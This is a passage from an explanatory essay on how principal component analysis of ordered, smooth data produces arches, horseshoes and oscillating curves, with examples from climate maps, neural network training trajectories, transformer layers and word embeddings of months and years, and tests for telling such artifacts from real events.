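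Delays could complicate this comparison too. Whatever the delays, responses to different reaches in the velocity-tuned simulation combine only three patterns (a constant, and the sine and cosine of the reach direction). But the delays add patterns across neurons, so such a population might also look simplest across conditions. The comparison is therefore the strongest evidence against tuning models when those models include realistic delays.

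Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found that a travelling wave of activity is enough to make a single condition rotate, but that the tendency of many conditions to rotate together depends mostly on how variation between conditions compares with variation within them. They also measured how sharply the paths turned before and after PCA, and found that projection could greatly exaggerate a turn or reverse its apparent direction. The plotted curve can therefore misrepresent even a real rotation.

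The controls are fairly good evidence that activity in the motor cortex is more than a fixed tuning curve with delays, but much weaker evidence that the cortex generates movements without continuing input. Kuzmina and colleagues mention simulated networks whose activity rotated with or without recurrent connections, the connections within a network that many researchers thought produced the rotations.

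### Maps of pressure and a moving jet

Climate scientists apply PCA to maps of quantities such as air pressure. Each row of the data table is a date and each column is a place. Each component's weights therefore form a map, called an empirical orthogonal function (EOF), and its scores form a time series.

The edges of the map can determine these patterns. If pressure at nearby places varies together and the correlation fades with distance in the same way everywhere, EOF1 has one sign over the whole map and is strongest in the middle. EOF2 has opposite signs in two halves, usually at either end of the longer side. Novembre and Stephens found a gradient first because their centring removed the average over the map. Climate scientists usually subtract each place's average over time instead, so the one-signed pattern remains. If they analyse only half the map, EOF2 will divide that half down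 its middle, although the weather is the same.

Shifts produce similar patterns. The jet stream is a band of strong wind high in the atmosphere, and its latitude varies. Let z be the average wind profile from south to north, and let the jet move by a distance τ with mean zero and variance σ². After subtracting the average over time, the Taylor expansion leaves

τz′ + (τ² − σ²)z″/2.

EOF1 is a dipole, with stronger wind on one side of the jet's usual position and weaker wind on the other. EOF2 contrasts the centre with both flanks. Its score is proportional to τ² − σ², so it depends only on the jet's position, although the pattern can look like a separate change in the jet's strength or width. Plotting the two scores against each other gives a parabola, an order-only bend with latitude as the order. Independent changes in the jet's strength would scatter the points around the curve.

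Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, review such pitfalls using large sets of climate simulations. They stress that EOFs are distinct from physical processes, and that reproducing a known pattern depends on the chosen period and map boundaries. They also examined what happens when patterns move, since PCA assumes that they stay in place. For three simulations running from 1850 to 2100, they calculated EOFs in sixteen overlapping 100-year periods.

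The first EOF of pressure over the North Atlantic was fairly stable. In each simulation, at least 88% of the correlations between its maps from different periods were above 0.8. For the third EOF, the figure was between 30% and 44%. A change in the third EOF's score over two centuries may therefore partly reflect a shift in the pattern itself.

Components with similar variances can also change places. The second and third EOFs of winter pressure in the Southern Hemisphere, known as the Pacific South American patterns, differ by only about one percentage point in their share of the variance. They swapped places in 0% to 93% of cases, depending on the climate model, though Shields and colleagues caution that these figures depend heavily on the sampling. Geometry may contribute, because the map runs all the way round the globe, and in a uniform climate the waves around it would come in pairs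 with equal variance, like those of the months. The real hemisphere is not uniform, so this can be only part of the explanation.

One remedy is to take the patterns from observations and measure how strongly they appear in each simulation. This prevents swapping, but Shields and colleagues consider it unsuitable for past or future climates in which the patterns themselves change. Another is to rotate the EOFs after extracting them. The rotated patterns are more local and often easier to interpret, but they still depend on where the analyst draws the edges of the map.

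## Training trajectories of neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in thousands of small steps. Each step is meant to lower the loss, a measure of error, on a small random batch of examples. The weights at any moment form a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so a training run is a path through thousands or millions of dimensions. To see this path, researchers save the weights at intervals, treat each saved copy as a row of a table, and apply PCA. The rows are ordered and neighbouring rows are similar, so PCA is likely to show a curve whatever the network learns.

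### Plots of saved weights

In *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, Lorch (2016) trained small networks on two standard image datasets. The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had 145,578 weights, which Lorch saved 1,000 times over 5,000 steps. The network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had 431,080 weights, which Lorch saved 2,000 times over 10,000 steps.

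Whenever training succeeded, PC1 rose steadily, while PC2 rose and then fell, usually turning about halfway through. Some later components traced circles or Lissajous curves. Lorch suggested that these curves came from momentum, since a 1999 theory treats training with momentum near a minimum as coupled, damped oscillators. The same patterns appeared with different training algorithms and both image datasets, and Lorch took them for dominant dynamics of training.

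A random walk has all these features, including the turn halfway through, without any oscillator. Its curves do not depend on its particular steps, so the consistency across experiments is also unsurprising.

Lorch's paths were jagged with low momentum and smooth with high momentum. A random walk with equal noise in 145,578 dimensions would give smooth curves at any momentum, so the jagged paths suggest the noise was concentrated in fewer directions or that something pulled the weights back.

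In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) saved the weights of a nine-layer image network after each pass through the data and plotted their path over a contour map of the loss. Two dimensions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path. They concluded that the path was very low-dimensional and mostly headed towards a nearby minimum. This fitted their finding that wide, nearly convex regions surround the minima of networks that train well.

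A random walk has no preferred direction, yet it puts 76% of its variance on two components, which is within the range Li and colleagues found for training trajectories. They measured positions relative to the final weights, which makes no difference if PCA then subtracts the mean as usual. Without that centring, a random walk would put 90% of its variation on the first two components, with 81% on the first and 9% on the second.

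Randomly chosen directions capture almost none of a network's movement during training. This is weak evidence that the path is low-dimensional, because in d dimensions a random direction captures on average 1/d of the variance of any set of points.

Other details of their plots are more informative. With small batches and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the path began to circle the solution late in training. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, the path bent sharply towards the minimum. They knew when the cut happened independently of the plot, so the bend is good evidence of a real change.

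Researchers still take high variance in the first two components as a sign that the training path is simple. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), these components held over 90% of the variance for a small image network and a toy classifier, and the paper infers that later components matter much less. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that the first two components held 78.7% and 16.4% of the variance for a network trained to solve a differential equation.

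In the second result, the network's path was smoother than a random walk with steady drift. A walk with enough drift to put 78.7% of the variance on PC1 would put only about 8% on PC2, half the network's share. The bend could still come from the order of the points alone.

### The comparison with random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the training trajectories of two models with a random walk, using windows of 1,500 steps from the start, middle and end of training. The larger model, ResNet-50-v2, has about 25 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps to classify photographs from ImageNet, and it reached an accuracy of 71.5%. PCA on so many weights was impractical, so they first used a random projection to reduce the weights to 30,000 dimensions, which roughly preserves distances. The smaller model was a linear classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps,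 and it reached an accuracy of 29.1%.

| | ResNet-50-v2 | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Close to a random walk, with extra variance on PC1 | More directed than a random walk, with variance concentrated on the first components |
| Middle | Curves almost identical to a random walk's, with extra variance on PC1 | Variances flatter after PC1, as for a walk with a pull towards a centre |
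| End | Weaker resemblance, with PC1 most dominant | Later components mostly noise |

Judging by the axes of the plots, the ResNet's trajectory ranged roughly 80 times as far along PC1 as along PC2 in the middle window, whereas the ratio for a random walk without drift is two. PC1 therefore held more than 99% of the variance, and the curves on the other axes described less than 1%. In a walk of 1,500 steps, a ratio of 80 requires a steady drift about as large as the random part of each step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also concluded that the network moves in a consistent direction over long spans of training.

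The NIPS 2018 conference published the paper along with its referees' reports. One referee found the mathematics imprecise. Another noted that researchers disagree about whether training on random batches behaves like a random walk with a pull, and asked why the comparison covered only the sixth convolutional layer of the ResNet. The published paper describes collecting all the weights, but its conclusion refers to "a layer", so the comparison may not have covered the whole network. The second referee also asked for a small, fully connected network, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added one trained on MNIST before publication. Its training trajectory also resembled a random walk with drift.

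The paper soon changed how some researchers plotted training. *GradVis* (2019) uses PCA to show a small image network spiralling into its minimum, but notes that a random walk with drift would look exactly like this. It proposes plotting the path along the directions in which the loss curves most steeply instead. These directions come from the loss rather than the path, so they do not automatically turn the order of the saved weights into waves.

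### Learning that looks random

A training trajectory can look like a random walk without being random. Steps at right angles to each other give the same plot whether they come from chance or from the training data, and the path from A to D had no randomness. The trajectory of a network that learned one thing after another, changing different weights each time, would therefore also look like a random walk.

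Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model to recover 10,000 fixed, unknown weights from random examples. The steps shrank exponentially during training. They then simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate, and its PCA plots looked very similar to the model's, even though the walk wasn't solving a problem. Plots of entire training runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also resembled those of the shrinking walk.

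Shrinking steps also change when PC2 turns. If the steps of a random walk keep halving at regular intervals, the Bessel function solution puts the turn shortly after the first halving. In a run with ten halvings, PC2 would turn about 11% of the way through. A reader could easily mistake this for a brief first phase of learning followed by a long second one, although the walk has no phases.

*The purposeful drunkard* therefore goes too far when it says that seeing a random walk in a learning process means the process is not learning. This would follow if the steps were known to be independent of the data, but a PCA plot cannot establish that. The ResNet's trajectory looked much like a random walk in the middle of training, while the network was learning to recognise photographs.

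### Weight samplers and layers

A sampler had misled Vaintrob, the post's author, and Panickssery while they were studying networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The sampler used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a step to lower the loss and then adds random noise. SGLD is meant to explore the weights near a trained network, not to improve the network. Before recognising the mistake, Vaintrob had warned other users of such samplers about the supposed bias.

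SGLD near a minimum resembles a random walk with a pull towards a centre, and the curves in such a walk's principal component projections disappear as the walk gets longer. A clean arch therefore suggests that the sampler has not yet explored the directions in which the pull is weakest, but it is not evidence of a hidden bias. Whether the incomplete exploration matters depends on what is being measured. Vaintrob and Panickssery's large-scale measurements had already stabilised, so the curve was no reason to distrust them.

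The post also warns about plots that follow a single input through the layers of a network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the position after each layer is a sum of updates, like a walker's position after several steps. There are also far more dimensions than layers. Vaintrob had seen researchers interpret the resulting arch as two behaviors, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers.

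PC1 and PC2 of a random walk would look the same. If the updates grew from layer to layer, the turn would move towards the later layers, the reverse of what happens when the steps shrink. A peak in the middle or late layers is therefore poor evidence that those layers do something special, although the layers may still perform quite different tasks. Good evidence of special behavior would come from a direction chosen before plotting, or from an experiment that removes the behavior by changing the middle layers.

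### Do turning points mark stages?

A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* cautioned against dismissing all such curves. If a network develops in stages, the commenter argued, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock" that measures how much the network has changed rather than how many steps it has taken. PC2 then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even if this comes early in training. PC3 and later components would subdivide development further. The commenter had proved only part of this and advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

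A small example shows how it could work. Suppose a network spends the first 10% of training at (0, 0), jumps to (1, 0) for the next 10%, and then jumps to (1, 1) for the remaining 80%. Measured from the starting point, its scores are:

| Stage | Share of training | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Third | 80% | 1.38 | 0.29 |

PC2 peaks during the second stage, so the turn does mark something real, although this stage ends a fifth of the way through training. But PC2 also turns in a random walk, which has no stages. The turn can therefore help locate stages already known to exist, but a study needs some other measurement to show that they exist.

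ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* recommends PCA and hidden Markov models for identifying distinct phases of training. A hidden Markov model divides a sequence into a few recurring states. This is more systematic than looking for boundaries in a plot, but the model could split steady movement into consecutive segments, so its boundaries also need independent confirmation.

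*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives evidence beyond PCA that a turn in its models' training paths reflected a real change. It used a score based on the models' predictions to find when in-context learning, the ability to predict text better with more preceding text, suddenly improved. It then applied PCA to several models' losses on individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. The paths turned in the same period, which was also when induction heads formed. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it will follow again.

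The best evidence that the pivot reflects more than the order of the saved models comes from a one-layer transformer. This model cannot form induction heads, its in-context learning did not improve, and its path had no pivot in that period. If the order alone caused the pivot, the one-layer model should have shown it too.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PCA curves to detect the boundaries between stages of training. They trained a small language model with about 3 million weights, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They applied PCA to the models' outputs on a fixed set of inputs, rather than to the weights, and smoothed the resulting curves.

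They looked for "forms", moments when the plot of every pair of components has either a cusp, where the curve stops and turns sharply, or a vertex, where it briefly follows a circle especially closely. This requirement is stricter than a turn of PC2, though a random walk comes close to meeting it. Halfway through, the walk has a vertex on the plots of PC2 against PC1 and PC3 against PC2, but not on the plot of PC3 against PC1.

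Their independent measurement was the local learning coefficient, which they estimated by running SGLD near the saved weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. A low value means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so the model is simpler in this sense. The coefficient rose and fell during training, and the researchers placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. The table compares the training steps of these boundaries with those of the nearest forms the researchers assigned to them.

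| Model | Boundary from the coefficient | Form on the PCA curve |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | none |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | none |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 |
| Linear rule | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Linear rule | 40,000 | 34,500 |
| Linear rule | 126,000 | 106,100 |
| Linear rule | 320,000 | 168,900 |

For the language model, both forms were within 8% of a stage boundary, but two other boundaries had no form. The match was looser for the linear rule, where the last form was much closer to the boundary at 126,000 steps than to the one it was matched with. The language model's first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A random walk gives similar shares of 61%, 15% and 7%, so these shares are not evidence of stages.

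The stages themselves have better support. The language model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer sequences, and later formed induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues found these changes by examining the model's predictions and internal structure, without using the curves. They reasonably treated the forms as corroboration for boundaries they had found with the coefficient. The title of a later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, refers to what the coefficient measures and doesn't mention the curves.

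### Several runs in one plot

Lorch suggested applying a single PCA to several training runs, which changes the artifact. If m random walks start from the same point and take unrelated steps in a space with very many dimensions, the largest differences are between the walks, and each of the first m − 1 components contrasts some walks with others. Every walk moves steadily away from the start along these components, without turning back. Independent random walks would therefore not produce a turn on PC2 that many runs share.

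A bend that appears in every training run could still be an artifact of ordering if all the runs learn the same things in the same order. According to *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024), Mao and colleagues found that networks of many architectures and sizes follow similar low-dimensional paths when their predictions are treated as probabilities. This similarity is evidence that the networks share a course of learning, but it doesn't show whether a bend in the path marks a distinct event in training.

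*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* compares 24 transformers trained from the same initial weights to predict numbers from examples of a linear rule. The transformers differed only in how many rules they saw in training, from one to an unlimited supply. Memorising the rules is the best strategy when there are few, but when there are very many, a transformer does nearly as well with ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new rules.

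In a single PCA of all the models' outputs on the same 512 sequences, the first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. They would explain about 7% for 24 independent random walks of equal size, so the runs shared a good deal of their movement.

With few rules, a model's path led directly to the point representing memorisation, and with very many it led to ridge regression and stayed there. With an intermediate number, the path bent towards ridge regression before turning away to memorisation. The researchers calculated the predictions of both ideal strategies and plotted them without including them in the PCA, so these reference points did not influence the components.

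The paper warns that turning points in such plots may be meaningless, and checks them against the models' errors on new rules. These errors should be lowest when a model comes closest to ridge regression. They reached their minimum when PC2 turned, after about 2,600 steps for the model with 16 rules and 14,700 steps for the one with 128. A bend that came from order alone would probably not follow the errors from run to run. This is strong evidence that the turn marks a real change of strategy and that PC2 carries information about which strategy a model is using. In that respect the curve is a two-variable bend, although the paper describes its overall shape as a deformed Lissajous curve.

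The position of a turn in a single run also depends on when researchers save the model. If they save a random walk at logarithmically spaced steps, with many copies early and few late, PC2 turns after roughly a fifth of the steps instead of halfway, because more rows of the table come from the early part of the walk. The study of 24 transformers combined logarithmic and even spacing. Its curves were similar when only the logarithmic copies were used, but fairly different with only the evenly spaced ones. Each saved model's error on new rules is the same regardless of how many other copies are in the table.

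## What the artifact predicts and what would contradict it

A reader with a curved plot and the data table behind it can check whether order and smoothness are enough to explain the curve. The mechanisms in the earlier sections predict the shape of each component and its share of the variance, how far apart the ends of the curve lie, and where PC2 turns.

| Signature | Open order | Closed order |
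|---|---|---|
| Shape of the components | Each has about half a wave more than the one before | Whole waves, in pairs of sine and cosine |
| Variance of PC1 relative to PC2 | 4 to 1 for a random walk, lower if similarity has a short range | 1 to 1 |
| Distance between the ends in the full space | Among the largest in the table | About the same as between neighbours |
| Turn of PC2 after removing half the series and refitting | In the middle of what remains | In the middle of what remains, because half a loop is an open order |

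The most useful prediction is the shape of each component. For random walks and most similarity kernels, PC1 changes sign once, PC2 twice and PC3 three times when plotted against an order that does not loop back on itself. Smoothness gives slow waves the most variance, so a fast wave that explains more variance than a slower one contradicts the artifact. This happens in the nuclear physics network, where the fast wave is the split between even and odd proton numbers.

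The variances are easier to misread. The ratio of 4 to 1 depends on the analyst having subtracted each column's mean. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) shows that without centring, the variances of a random walk are proportional to 1/(k − ½)². PC1 then has nine times the variance of PC2, and PC2 reverses direction a third of the way through the walk. Drift also raises the ratio. In a closed walk, the drop of 4 to 1 comes between PC2 and PC3. A ratio near 4 is compatible with a random walk, but also with an oval cloud of points twice as long as it is wide.

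### Removing half of the series

If a bend comes only from the order, PC2 turns in the middle of whatever series the analyst collected. Cutting the series in half and running PCA again should therefore move the turn. PCA has to be rerun because deleting points from the old plot leaves the turn where it was.

A walk of eight positions, with seven equal steps at right angles to each other, gives these PC2 scores:

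| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| First four only | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | | | | |

In the full walk, PC2 falls steadily over the first four positions. If PCA is run on only those same four positions, PC2 reverses direction halfway through them.

A real event has a fixed position. Suppose a path runs straight for 400 positions, turns at a right angle, and runs straight for another 600. Every component changes at a constant rate along each straight stretch, so PC2 can turn only at the corner. The table compares this path with a random walk and with a random walk whose steps halve in size every 100 positions.

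| Rows in the PCA | Random walk | Path with an event at 400 | Walk with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 400 | about 110 |
| First 500 | 250 | 400 | about 100 |
| Last 500 | 750 | no turn | about 600 |

The last column shows why the test needs both halves. With shrinking steps, most of the movement happens early, so removing the late positions hardly changes where PC2 turns. An analyst who kept only the first half would wrongly conclude that something happened near position 100. The second half also has a turn, at about the same distance from its start, whereas the path with a real event has no bend once the event is removed.

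Real data usually mix steady movement with random steps, which makes the result less clear. In the first 500 positions, the corner at 400 and the random steps contribute about equally to PC2 when the steady movement is around 18% of the length of a random step. With less steady movement, the turn drifts towards the middle even though the event is real. The test also gives little information about an event near the middle of the rows kept, so cutting the series in several places is useful.

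### Steps instead of positions

Another check is to apply PCA to the steps, the differences between successive values. Onatski and Wang advise economists always to compare this analysis with one of the levels, the values themselves. The steps of a random walk are independent, so the waves and the dominant components disappear. On the path with the corner, the steps before position 400 all point one way and the later steps all point another, so a single component separates them, and its score jumps at position 400.

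Differencing works less well when the columns behave differently. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a series that keeps 99% of its deviation from the average at each step, next to a true random walk. The two look very similar, yet the usual procedure differences only the random walk. The paper proposes forecasting every series the same way, from its own past, and applying PCA to the forecast errors.

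If the forecast reaches too far ahead, the artifact returns. For a monthly random walk, the error of a two-year forecast is the sum of the last 24 steps. The errors of neighbouring months share 23 of those steps, so the errors are smooth again. Hamilton and colleagues found in simulations that two-year errors worked well with 50 years of data, but they recommend forecasting a year or a month ahead for shorter records.

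### Why shuffling gives the wrong answer

Reordering whole rows of the data can't show whether an arch is an artifact, even though shuffling is a common way to test a pattern. PCA ignores row order, so each point keeps its scores and the arch doesn't change. Only a line connecting the points in row order would change.

In the 2025 discussion below *The purposeful drunkard*, a commenter suggested a stronger test that involves "resampling the data to break its correlation structure", running PCA on each resampled table, and checking whether the original eigenvalues are unusually large. The natural way to resample is to shuffle each column separately. This destroys the arch, but a pure random walk would then appear highly significant.

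A random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions typically has 61% of its variance on PC1. Shuffling each column separately removes the similarity between neighbouring rows and spreads the variance over nearly a thousand components, the largest of which holds only about 0.2%. More than a dozen components of the original walk exceed that. The test correctly rejects independence between rows, but nobody expects the rows of a time series to be independent, and the test does not show whether the components mean anything beyond smoothness.

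Neuroscientists have had the same argument about whether attention is rhythmic. In *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, Re, Tosato and colleagues (2022) defend shuffling in time as a clean test of the hypothesis that there is no temporal structure. To find out whether the structure is periodic, they recommend also modeling the spectrum and separating its periodic part from its non-periodic part. A similar step is possible with principal components. If variance otherwise falls smoothly from slow waves to fast ones, but one pair of waves has far more variance than its position suggests, smoothness alone does not explain that pair.

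A shuffle can also leave too much of the data's structure intact. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron in the motor cortex data, the principal components still traced clear curves because every neuron had kept its usual moment of peak activity.

A fair comparison keeps the smoothness and removes only the effect in question, as Uhlig's simulated economic series did. The details of the simulation may matter less than the persistence, since Onatski and Wang found very similar components in series that only switch occasionally between two states. For a single long path, one could multiply each step by 1 or −1 at random and add the steps up again. This preserves each step's size and place in the series but removes any lasting direction. If the new paths bend as strongly as the original and turn at the same place, the turn is not evidence of an event. The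 method suits steps that are otherwise independent, because it also removes momentum.

### Two components and one variable

A high share of variance on PC1 and PC2 means that a flat plot loses little, but it doesn't show how many variables lie behind the data. There may be only one, since a curve in a plane needs two coordinates even if a single number gives the position along it. Dyer and Kording's commentary gives the example of a dinosaur drawn with one line. The drawing spreads over both components, but they note that a method based on distances along the line would recover its single dimension. There may also be far more than two variables, as in a random walk whose steps go in thousands of independent directions.

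A more informative test is how well a point's position in the order predicts its PC2 score. If points at the same position always have the same PC2 score, PC2 adds no information beyond the order. If their scores differ by more than the measurement error, something else also varies and needs to be identified.

A component's weights can help distinguish an artifact from real structure. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, the columns of the data table were predictions made after different numbers of examples. PC2 depended most on the predictions for the third, fourth and fifth examples, and the models' two strategies, memorisation and ridge regression, differ most on the early examples. A random walk with equal noise in every column would not systematically give more weight to those columns. The weights therefore support interpreting PC2 as a contrast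 between the strategies, independently of where the curve turns.

### What an intervention on a model adds

Researchers can steer a neural network, which means changing its internal state and observing the output. With the right kind of change, steering can show that the network uses a curve, which PCA cannot show.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved a language model's internal state along curves fitted through its average states for weekdays, months, letters and ages. The model's answers passed through the intermediate items in order. This happened for both cyclic sequences, such as weekdays, and open ones, such as ages, so this result cannot distinguish a closed loop from an arch. It also cannot show that a bend in the curve encodes a second variable, because a model that used only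 an item's position in the sequence would respond the same way.

When Wurgaft and colleagues instead moved the state in a straight line between two items, the answer tended to jump between items that were not neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar contrast for states that represent the mean of a distribution, where moving in a straight line pushed the predictions far from the intended ones. These results are good evidence against treating the states as lying on a straight line, but a bend that reflects only the order of the items would also produce the jump.

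To see why, take two positions L steps apart on a path whose steps are at right angles. Move a fraction s of the way along the straight line between them. The squared distance to a position that lies a fraction u of the way along the path is

L(s² + u(1 − 2s)).

Before the halfway point, 1 − 2s is positive, so the nearest position is the start (u = 0). After it, the nearest position is the end (u = 1). Exactly halfway, the distance doesn't depend on u, so every position on that stretch of path is equally near. For the path from A to D, the halfway point is the centre of the cube, 0.87 from all four corners. If a model answers with the item whose usual state is nearest, its answer will stay at the start and then jump straight to the end.

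Accuracy after removing components is a similarly weak test. *From Neurons to Neutrons* reports that the nuclear physics network kept most of its performance with only a few leading components, and takes this as evidence that the components are meaningful. They do carry information the network needs, but PC1 of a random walk already gives every position in order, so phantom oscillations could pass this test too.

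To look for a second variable, an experimenter has to move off the curve by changing the other coordinate while keeping an item's place in the order fixed. *From Neurons to Neutrons* comes closer to this in two further experiments. One mapped the network's predicted binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, over the whole plane of two components, including the areas between the embeddings. The other fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its dimensions one at a time. Lengthening the helix shifted the predictions by a constant amount, while widening it made the downward arcs in the predictions sharper. Length and width therefore affect the output differently, which movement along the curve could not have shown. The evidence is still moderate, because most of the plane corresponds to no real nucleus and training never constrained the network's output there.

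To find out whether a curve closes, the experimenter has to cross the gap between its ends. If December and January are neighbours in the model, a state halfway between them should produce a mixture of those two months, just as a state halfway between May and June produces a mixture of May and June. If the curve is open, the halfway state is far from both ends and may be no closer to them than to the months in the middle, so the answer should be spread over many months or be something unrelated. Wurgaft and colleagues saw unrelated words overtake every individual item near the middle of some straight lines. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the halfway state behaves like one between ordinary neighbours, because a jump from one end to the other is uninformative by itself.

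Even a closed loop does not necessarily represent a cycle. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position ranges from a wall at one end to a goal at the other, but the network's states formed a closed curve because the network represented those two visually distinctive places similarly.

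## How language statistics produce circles and ripples

Words for neighbouring times tend to appear in the same passages of text. January appears with February more often than with August, and a year appears with the next year more often than with one a century later. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues showed that this pattern is enough to put months on a circle and years on a rippled arch. The mathematics is the same as for the voting data, with words in place of legislators.

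### From word counts to coordinates

The theory starts with word2vec, a simple model from 2013 that gives every word one fixed embedding. Word2vec learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window of text. For unrelated words, P_ij equals P_iP_j. The normalised co-occurrence of two words measures the departure from this:

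M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

If two words appear together twice as often as chance predicts, M_ij is 1/1.5, or 0.67. M_ij is close to the logarithm of the ratio P_ij/(P_iP_j), which is 0.69 here, but it cannot exceed 2.

Karkada and colleagues showed in 2025 that word2vec approximately finds the embeddings whose inner products best match M. With d dimensions, the solution is the d leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. This is the last step of classical scaling, with M as the Gram matrix. One can therefore predict a PCA plot of the months by taking the twelve rows and columns of M for the months, centring them and finding the eigenvectors.

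The prediction is exact only if the embeddings have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues. For Wikipedia text, about half of M's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory usually gets the overall size of the components wrong, although the frequencies and relative sizes fit.

### Months: whole waves

The central assumption, translation symmetry, is that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then co-occur as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Karkada and colleagues checked this in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and found that the co-occurrence of months did depend mainly on the interval, falling roughly exponentially as the interval grew. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated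 the check on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words and found that the interval alone explained 87% of the variation in co-occurrence between months.

The months form a closed order, so their part of M is circulant and its eigenvectors are whole waves. Karkada and colleagues place each order on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes the possible frequencies k = π, 2π, 3π and so on, for one, two or three cycles a year. For an exponential kernel with range σ, the amplitude of a wave is

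√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)).

The kernel has to add up similarities across years, because "January" in a sentence about April may mean the previous January or the next one.

With σ = 1, the amplitude is 0.43 for one cycle a year and 0.22 for two. PC1 and PC2 form a circle, and PC3 and PC4 form a circle about half as wide, which the months go around twice. Plotting PC3 as height above the first circle gives a saddle-shaped curve, which several papers compare to a Pringle crisp. The second cycle can appear without a half-yearly pattern in the text, because any kernel with a sharp peak contains faster waves.

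Storan and colleagues found that the median angle between successive months was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°. After alignment, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

### Years: a horseshoe with ripples

Historical years form an open order, and the frequencies are no longer multiples of π. The amplitude formula stays the same. PC1, PC3 and the other components that are antisymmetric about the middle year meet the condition derived earlier for the exponential kernel,

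tan k = −σk,

and the symmetric ones, after centring, must satisfy

tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²).

The earlier example with a range of 2 gave the first two components, and these equations add the finer ones:

| Component | k | Cycles from first year to last | Amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 1.84 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 52% |
| PC2 | 3.19 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 18% |
| PC3 | 4.82 | 1.53 | 0.21 | 8% |
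| PC4 | 6.31 | 2.01 | 0.16 | 5% |

PC3 reverses direction twice along the sequence of years, so a three-dimensional plot shows ripples that are not visible in the flat arch of PC1 and PC2. Each further component adds a finer and weaker ripple, with the amplitude of the kth component roughly proportional to 1/k. The bends do not correspond to events in particular years.

This curve is the horseshoe that Diaconis and colleagues derived for members of Congress. Their frequencies a satisfy

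a cot(a/2) = −1 and tan(a/2) = a/(2 + 3a²).

Their scale is half as long, so a = 2k. The first condition then becomes tan k = −2k, and the second becomes tan k = k/(1 + 6k²). These are the conditions for the years with σ = 2, since σ(1 + σ) is then 6. The eigenvalues differ by a factor of four, with a factor of two from the length of the scale and another from the −½ in classical scaling. This changes the size of the plot but not its shape. The newer solution is more general because it covers every value of σ and also the closed order.

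Karkada and colleagues do not cite the horseshoe paper by Diaconis and colleagues, anything by Guttman or Kendall, or any work from ecology. For the exponential kernel, they cite a 1957 engineering paper by Youla on random functions. They use the word "horseshoe-like" in a caption about points on a two-dimensional grid. Storan and colleagues cite a book by Diaconis on group theory, but not the horseshoe paper. The omission doesn't affect the proofs, but readers of this work miss the older warnings about what can be concluded from such a curve.

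### The fit to embeddings and to a language model

In embeddings from Wikipedia, plotting any two principal components of the years against each other gave Lissajous curves close to the predicted ones. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates followed the curves predicted for a closed order. They computed these embeddings directly from M, so the fit confirms that how often two dates or years co-occur depends mostly on the time between them, but it can't show that a language model learns the same geometry in training.

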